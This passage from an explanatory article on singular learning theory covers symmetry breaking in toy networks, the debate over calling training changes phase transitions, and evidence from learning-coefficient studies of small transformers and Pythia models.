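The last column is 720 divided by the order of the group. The 5-gon has six choices of missing feature and twelve ways to arrange the other five around the pentagon. The data lead the network to store five features in a pentagon with particular lengths and biases, but chance determines which feature it leaves out. The arbitrary choice therefore affects whether the network represents a feature at all, whereas in the earlier examples it affected only where the network stored one.

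The number of equivalent arrangements also slightly affects the Bayesian transition. Counting mirror images separately, there are 144 families of pentagons and 120 of hexagons, each a full circle of rotated copies. Including this difference in the free energy raises the predicted transition point by only about ten examples.

Unequal importance breaks the relabelling symmetry explicitly. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments with dense features, the network stored the five most important ones, so importance decided which were left out. The rotation symmetry survives because importance weights the outputs and doesn't affect the hidden plane. A finite dataset also breaks the relabelling symmetry slightly. In 1,000 random examples, each of six equally likely features appears about 167 times, give or take 12. Leaving out a feature that appears less often increases the loss slightly less, so the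 dataset biases which features are left out, much as a weak magnetic field biases the direction of a magnet's spins.

### What happens in training

A Bayesian phase transition is a change in the posterior as the size of the dataset changes, while a dynamical transition happens within one training run, usually with a fixed dataset. The two need not coincide, so Chen and colleagues also trained networks on 1,000 examples by stochastic gradient descent.

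One set of runs started close to a 4-gon, with a little random noise added to the weights. This starting point was chosen so that the runs would pass through high-loss critical points early on. A second set of 400 runs started from samples of the posterior at n = 100. Neither set started at W = 0, so the runs do not show the initial symmetry breaking.

The loss settled on plateaus that matched known polygons. One observed sequence ended with the steps 4⁺ → 5 → 5⁺. At each step, the loss dropped suddenly and the estimated λ rose. The estimates were sometimes negative for the flattest critical points, which a true λ cannot be, but their ranking was still informative. Neither step lowered the order of the symmetry group, which rose from 8 to 10 and then stayed at 10. The step from the 4⁺-gon to the 5-gon did not simply add symmetries either, because 8 does not divide 10 and so the first group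 cannot be a subgroup of the second.

Chen and colleagues proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that every dynamical transition in training has a corresponding Bayesian transition between the same two solutions. A dynamical transition that lowers the loss can have a Bayesian counterpart if λ rises, because the two solutions' free energies then cross at some n. If λ and c both fell along with the loss, the new solution would have the lower free energy at every n, so there would be no Bayesian transition.

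Chen and colleagues calculate that the probabilities of the 4⁺-gon and the 5-gon cross at n ≈ 380. By the same formula, those of the 5-gon and the 5⁺-gon cross at n ≈ 1,600, when the 6-gon is already more probable than either. A Bayesian antecedent can therefore be a change in the relative probability of two solutions even when neither is the most probable. The evidence was inconclusive for two transitions between 4-gons in which some corners had permanently inactive outputs. Their predicted crossings are at small n, where the formula is least reliable and small errors in λ or c can remove the crossing.

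The converse of the hypothesis does not hold in these experiments. Chen and colleagues never saw a training run go from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, even though the posterior favours the 6-gon at the 1,000 examples they used. They suggest that the two regions may be far apart or separated by a barrier, or that the transition may be very unlikely.

The exact loss supports the idea of a barrier. At a 5-gon whose missing feature has a clearly negative bias, the output for that feature is off for every input, so no example, and therefore no random batch, produces a gradient for its column or bias. At the 5⁺-gon the output is on, but a short sixth column still raises the loss if the pentagon stays fixed, because interference from the other five features adds about twice as much to the loss as representing the sixth removes. At W = 0, by contrast, any growth in the columns lowers the loss.

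### The dispute over "phase transition"

These experiments were an early test case for a broader research programme. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) proposed to understand trained networks by studying the transitions in which their internal structure forms. They conjectured that most of the sudden changes that researchers call phase transitions in training are phase transitions in the sense of singular learning theory. They acknowledged that a single training run resembles the path of one particle, for which physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition. They argued that training is still connected to the theory because the geometry of the loss shapes both the posterior and the path of training.

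Hoogland and colleagues also listed ways the programme could fail. Most structure might form gradually, or transitions might be so frequent that studying them simplifies nothing. Individual transitions might involve too much of the network to interpret, or the structures they create might be too isolated from one another to explain the whole network. Timaeus, a research organisation founded in 2023 to pursue this work, said the strongest criticism it knew was the uncertainty about how common transitions are.

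A commenter on the LessWrong post announcing Timaeus questioned whether anyone had established that phase transitions occur when larger networks train. Many loss curves are S-shaped, with a slow start, a rapid drop and a slow finish. The commenter argued that this shape can arise when several components of a network must develop together, because each is of little use until the others work. The commenter understood a phase transition as a change in the minima of an energy, which an S-shaped curve need not involve.

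Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who co-wrote the toy-model paper and helped develop the research programme, replied by separating the two meanings. A Bayesian transition corresponds to a first-order transition in statistical physics, while a dynamical transition is a looser notion from dynamical systems theory. Murfet argued that, for large enough n, linking them depends mainly on whether λ rises, which researchers can estimate. He conceded that nobody had yet established Bayesian transitions in larger networks, but he thought there was reason to be fairly confident that they exist.

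The commenter's mechanism and Murfet's dynamical transitions are compatible. In the linear network with one hidden layer, each layer learns slowly until the other has grown, and the network moves from one saddle to the next. Murfet agreed that the toy examples of the commenter's mechanism were dynamical transitions. But researchers can't tell from an S-shaped curve alone which critical points are involved, whether a symmetry broke, or whether the posterior has a matching transition. So it is reasonable for the commenter to ask them to say which meaning they intend.

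In a review of the post by Hoogland and colleagues, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy considered the programme one of the most interesting in the field, but doubted that phase transitions should be its central object. She would have put more emphasis on why networks generalise to new data, which singular learning theory might explain whether or not phase transitions matter. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) later presented the theory in terms closer to hers, as a way to predict generalisation by relating data to a model's internal structure.

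Kosoy also argued that the theory does not explain what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models, and that it describes ideal Bayesian inference, which is computationally intractable, instead of stochastic gradient descent. She suggested extending the theory to a tractable sampling method, perhaps with a geometric quantity that determines how long the method takes to approach the posterior. The time taken matters in the toy model, where the posterior favours the hexagon with 1,000 examples, but the observed training runs that reached a pentagon never went on to form a hexagon.

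## Evidence from larger trained networks

For larger networks, nobody can write the loss as a short formula and list its critical points, so researchers look for signs of symmetry breaking in the weights, in estimates of λ and in the effects of changing the training data. Ziyin and colleagues make the broadest claim. They hypothesize that the breaking and restoration of parameter symmetries largely determine when a network learns, how complex it becomes and how its layers represent the data. They support this with earlier results and small experiments.

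### Distance from the symmetric state

To measure how far a symmetry has broken, Ziyin and colleagues average the weights θ over all the transformations in the symmetry group. This gives a symmetric state Pθ, and the symmetry-breaking distance is

Δ = |θ − Pθ|².

For a swap of two neurons, averaging moves both to the midpoint between them, so Δ is half the squared distance between their weights. The symmetry counts as broken once Δ passes a threshold, usually between 0.05 and 0.2. A layer of 64 neurons has 2,016 pairs, so the method sorts the neurons by the size of their weights and compares only the 63 neighbouring pairs.

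The main example is a "student" network with five layers of 64 tanh neurons, which learned to copy a fixed random "teacher" of the same shape from 300 examples. The student's weights started close to zero, with neurons about 10⁻⁴ apart on average. The loss fell in stages over 50,000 steps, and pairs of neurons crossed the threshold during the periods of fast learning.

This result is a correlation, and the set-up makes some correlation likely whatever the cause. A network with tiny weights outputs values near zero, so its loss can't fall far until some weights grow. As they grow, the distances between neurons that aren't identical grow too, and eventually pass any fixed threshold. Δ can also be large for two neurons that play the same role, such as a tanh neuron and its sign-flipped copy. The calculation for two tanh neurons is better evidence of a cause, because there the curvature explains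 why the pair separates.

In another experiment, Ziyin and colleagues intervened on the parameter symmetries of ResNet18, a standard image network. They first trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Such networks usually show neural collapse, in which all images of a class end up with nearly the same activations in the last layers. The researchers then trained a second ResNet18 with a method that removes the symmetries (one simple way is to add fixed randomness to the model). In the second network, the differences between the activations for images of the same class no longer vanished.

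They infer that neural collapse requires the symmetry between neurons. But their appendix shows that both networks' representations still used only a few directions, though the gaps in the spectrum were smaller for the second network. The safer conclusion is that removing the symmetries weakened the collapse. The experiment is also evidence about how symmetry is restored rather than how it breaks, because with the symmetries in place, weight decay and noise can push neurons back together and simplify the representation.

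In further student-teacher runs, the student ended up with more near-identical neurons when the labels were noisier, the inputs were weaker or the teacher was simpler. The data therefore influence how many distinct neurons form, but they cannot determine which neurons become distinct, because the neurons are interchangeable.

Training noise can also remove some of the arbitrariness. Ziyin and colleagues prove that once stochastic gradient descent has settled in a deep linear network, its noise leads to solutions whose hidden layers match up to a rotation and an overall scale, even between networks of different depths and widths that receive differently transformed inputs. The noise therefore explicitly breaks most of the layers' symmetry under invertible maps, and only the rotation remains arbitrary.

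They also use "spontaneous symmetry breaking" for cases where strong regularisation makes the symmetric state the favoured one. Physicists would call this restoring a symmetry, as happens when a magnet is heated.

They concede that symmetry usually needs something else, such as weight decay or noise, to produce the effects they describe. They also concede that some of these effects can occur without any symmetry, and that a more fundamental principle, perhaps from topology, may underlie it.

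### Stages in a small language model

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A transformer keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. Its attention heads read from the vectors at earlier positions and add their output to the current one. Each layer sums the outputs of its heads, so swapping two heads in a layer leaves the network's output unchanged, just as swapping two neurons does.

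In *Single-Nodal Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in NLP Models*, Rosner, Gross and colleagues (2026) found that each of the 12 heads in the last layer of a six-layer model could predict only about 3,500 of 28,273 tokens alone, and a single output node only about four. They call this spontaneous because nothing in training assigns tokens to heads. However, a single node would usually favour only a few tokens even with random output weights.

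Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked λ, the local learning coefficient, while training a language model with about 3 million parameters. The model had two layers of eight heads and none of the neuron layers that transformers usually also contain. To estimate λ, they let the weights wander at random near their current values, with a pull towards low loss, and measured how much the loss rose on average:

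λ̂ = nβ × (average nearby loss − loss at the current weights).

Here n is the number of examples, and β controls how strongly the process favours low loss. Each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds about 1/(2nβ) to the average loss, and therefore about ½ to λ̂, as in the toy model. Strictly, λ is defined only at a minimum, and a network in the middle of training has not reached one.

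Hoogland and colleagues used plateaus in the curve of λ̂ to divide the 50,000 training steps into five stages and then looked for changes in the network.

| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in λ̂ | What the network acquired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | predictions from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | common sequences of three or four tokens, use of position |
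| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | heads that attend to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | induction heads, which continue repeated sequences |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | no significant change found |

Runs from other random starting points went through similar stages, so chance does not seem to determine their order. But the match between λ̂ and the network's abilities is again a correlation, and Hoogland and colleagues leave the question of cause to future work.

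In LM3, λ̂ and the loss both fall, so by the free energy formula this stage may have no Bayesian counterpart. A second transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, learned to solve regression problems from examples in its input and showed the same effect more strongly. In two late stages, its λ̂ fell by 12.3 and then 44.1 while the loss still fell slightly.

During those two stages, many weights in the second model's final normalisation layer went to zero, as did weights in the output layer. Flipping the signs of a normalisation weight and the output weights it feeds leaves the output unchanged, and the symmetric state is the one where they are all zero. The change therefore looks more like restoring a symmetry than breaking one. Hoogland and colleagues say that a full theory of such stages is an open problem.

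*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) studied Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, two larger language models with public training checkpoints. Most features began to form around step 1,000, some gradually and some abruptly. Feature directions before and after that point were almost at right angles, which indicates that the features were reorganised but doesn't show that the new directions were arbitrary.

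### How attention heads come to differ

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) estimated λ separately for each of the 16 heads in the 3-million-parameter model, varying only that head's weights. This shows which heads are changing, which an estimate for the whole network doesn't. The heads' λ̂ curves over training started out similar and then diverged. Clustering the curves by shape produced groups that matched the types of head the researchers had identified from behaviour. Heads that memorised many common token sequences ended with a higher λ̂ than heads that followed a simple rule, such as the two induction heads.

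The two induction heads had almost the same λ̂ on ordinary text but different values on computer code. Removing the head with the higher value on code mainly worsened predictions of repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. One first-layer head changed roles during training. At step 8,500 it handled one set of sequences, but by the end it apparently served mainly to pass information to a second-layer head that matches nested brackets.

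The diverging curves resemble the separation of two tanh neurons, but they don't show that a symmetry broke. The heads start from different random weights, so they are never identical, and two heads with the same λ can compute different things. λ is also the same for all equivalent solutions, so it can't be used to tell which one training has reached. To show spontaneous breaking, researchers would need evidence that the heads were still interchangeable when they began to specialise and that they take different roles in different runs.

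In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared four language models that differed only in their initial weights and the order of the training data. They described each token in its context by 16 numbers, called susceptibilities. Each number measures how the loss on that token varies together with the overall loss when one head's weights move slightly. For each model, they drew a map that places tokens with similar susceptibilities close together. The four maps were very similar, with the same kinds of token in the same regions. Relabelling the heads doesn't change the distances between tokens, so the maps show the part of the organisation that the data determine, but not which head does what.

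### The subspace of an induction circuit

Induction heads also provide a more specific candidate for spontaneous breaking. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later just "Ada". An induction circuit predicts "Lovelace" in two steps. First, a head in the first layer writes information about each token into the residual stream at the next position, which marks the position of "Lovelace" as coming after "Ada". Then, at the second "Ada", a head in the next layer finds that marked position and copies its token as the prediction.

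This only works if the second head reads from the subspace of the residual stream that the first head writes to, but the task doesn't determine which subspace that is. If we know where the first head writes, we can infer where the second head reads, just as we can infer the positions of the other atoms in a crystal from a few of them, even though the whole crystal could have formed elsewhere.

If the first head writes to a rotated subspace and the second reads from it, the signal between them stays the same, as in a linear hidden layer. But the residual stream also carries the tokens and the output of every other head. Rotating everything that reads from or writes to the stream is an exact symmetry, although normalisation can restrict which rotations are allowed. Moving only the induction circuit to another subspace can make it interfere with other information, so this is at best an approximate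 symmetry. By the time the circuit forms, the rest of the network may already make some subspaces more likely than others, and Adam can also bias training towards particular directions.

A natural order parameter for an induction circuit is the overlap between the subspace that the first head writes to and the one that the second reads from. It measures how well the heads match, but not which subspace they use. In Hoogland and colleagues' model, the future members of the induction circuit began to share a subspace during stage LM2, before their attention patterns or the network's predictions changed measurably. This fits the symmetry-breaking argument but does not establish that the choice of subspace was arbitrary. Researchers could test that by comparing the subspace across several runs, measuring it relative to the token vectors because the raw directions differ between runs anyway.

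### Changing the training data

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, changed the training data to steer what a network learns, much as a weak field steers a magnet. They measured how the posterior around a trained network responds to a small change in the data. If the vector dh describes the change in the data, dμ the change in some measured properties of the network, and χ the matrix of susceptibilities, then

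dμ = χ dh.

They invert this relation to find the smallest change in the data that should produce a desired change in the network.

They first targeted the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter model. They identified the tokens most closely associated with it, mostly the continuations of repeated sequences, and multiplied their weight in the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4, training four models for each setting. With a multiplier of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With multipliers of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and became stronger. Models with a multiplier of 1 typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a multiplier of 4 often had three. So the data strongly influence whether and when the circuit forms and how many heads it uses, but the number of heads can still vary between runs on the same data.

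The second experiment is a closer analogue of a field settling into one of several minima. Small transformers learned to classify strings of parentheses as correctly nested or not. The training set left out every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but is wrongly nested, such as "))((". A network can therefore classify all the training examples correctly either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. Testing it on the omitted strings shows which rule it has learned, because only a network that compares counts accepts them.

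Both solutions have the same training loss, so the posterior odds of nesting over counting are roughly n^(λ_count − λ_nest) by the free energy formula. Adding examples that raise λ for one solution should therefore favour the other. Wang and Murfet used the susceptibilities to find such examples and trained 100 networks on each version of the data.

| Training data | Intended effect | Measured effect on λ̂ | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
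|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | none | 0.310 |
| With extra "almost nested" strings | raise λ for nesting | rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| With extra "almost equal" strings | raise λ for counting | fell for both, but further for nesting | 0.497 |

An accuracy near 1 means the network checks nesting, and an accuracy near 0 means it compares counts. All 100 networks in the second row learned to compare counts. The results in the third row also moved in the intended direction, but by a different mechanism than predicted. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data may have been too large for a linear approximation. The argument also assumes that ordinary training tends to find solutions that the posterior favours, which remains a hypothesis.

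A symmetry relates the two directions of a magnet, but no parameter symmetry can turn nesting into counting, because they give different answers on the omitted strings. They can also have different values of λ, which symmetric copies of a solution cannot. The experiment therefore shows that the data can affect which of two different solutions a network learns, even when both have the same training loss. On the original data, most networks counted and some checked nesting. The difference came from the initial weights and the order of the examples, so chance affected what the network computed, as it did with the missing feature in the pentagon.

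### Does λ add anything to curvature?

The studies of language models above rely heavily on estimates of λ. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, examined how much information these estimates add beyond ordinary curvature. They studied all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-1B, which has 144 components (attention heads and layers of neurons), on the task of closing nested brackets correctly. They first identified a circuit of 26 components that carries out this task, using only interventions such as setting a component's output to zero. They could then compare the geometry of the loss with the components' roles, which they had established independently.

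If the loss near the trained weights is quadratic, with curvatures μᵢ along its different directions, the estimate becomes

λ̂ = ½ Σ sμᵢ/(1 + sμᵢ).

The setting s combines how strongly the sampler favours low loss with how far it may move the weights. Each direction adds about ½ to the estimate λ̂ if its curvature is well above 1/s and almost nothing if it is well below. Ji and colleagues calculated this sum from curvature alone and compared it with the effect of the next term in the loss, which is quartic. As long as the weights stayed close enough to preserve the network's predictions, the quartic term typically changed the estimate by about 0.03%, so λ̂ in this region was almost entirely a count of curved directions.

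That count had no natural cutoff in Pythia-1B, because the curvatures ran from large to small without a gap. The hexagon in the toy model, by contrast, has a clear division between curved and flat directions. Raising s from 10⁴ to 10⁶ raised the estimate roughly fifteenfold. The usual sampling method also moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. Beyond curvature, the method mostly measured a trend common to the whole model, which did not identify a component's role.

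The count still contained information that the total curvature did not. Changes in a component's total curvature between checkpoints correlated at 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing that component, but also at 0.50 with the median change across all components, so most of this was a shared trend. For the count at large s, the corresponding correlations were 0.40 and 0.13, so it was more specific to the individual component. However, the count's correlation with a component's own effect was 0.47 for components outside the circuit and only 0.09 for those inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important by growing along directions that the data already constrain, which raises the curvature without adding directions to the count.

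This also limits what λ̂ can show about symmetry. As long as the matrices inside an attention head keep full rank, their symmetry under invertible maps contributes the same number of flat directions throughout training, so a change in λ̂ must come from something else. The match between geometry and function may also be specific to the task. At the final checkpoint, ranking the components by estimated λ and by the effect of removing them gave a correlation of 0.64 on the artificial bracket strings but 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit.
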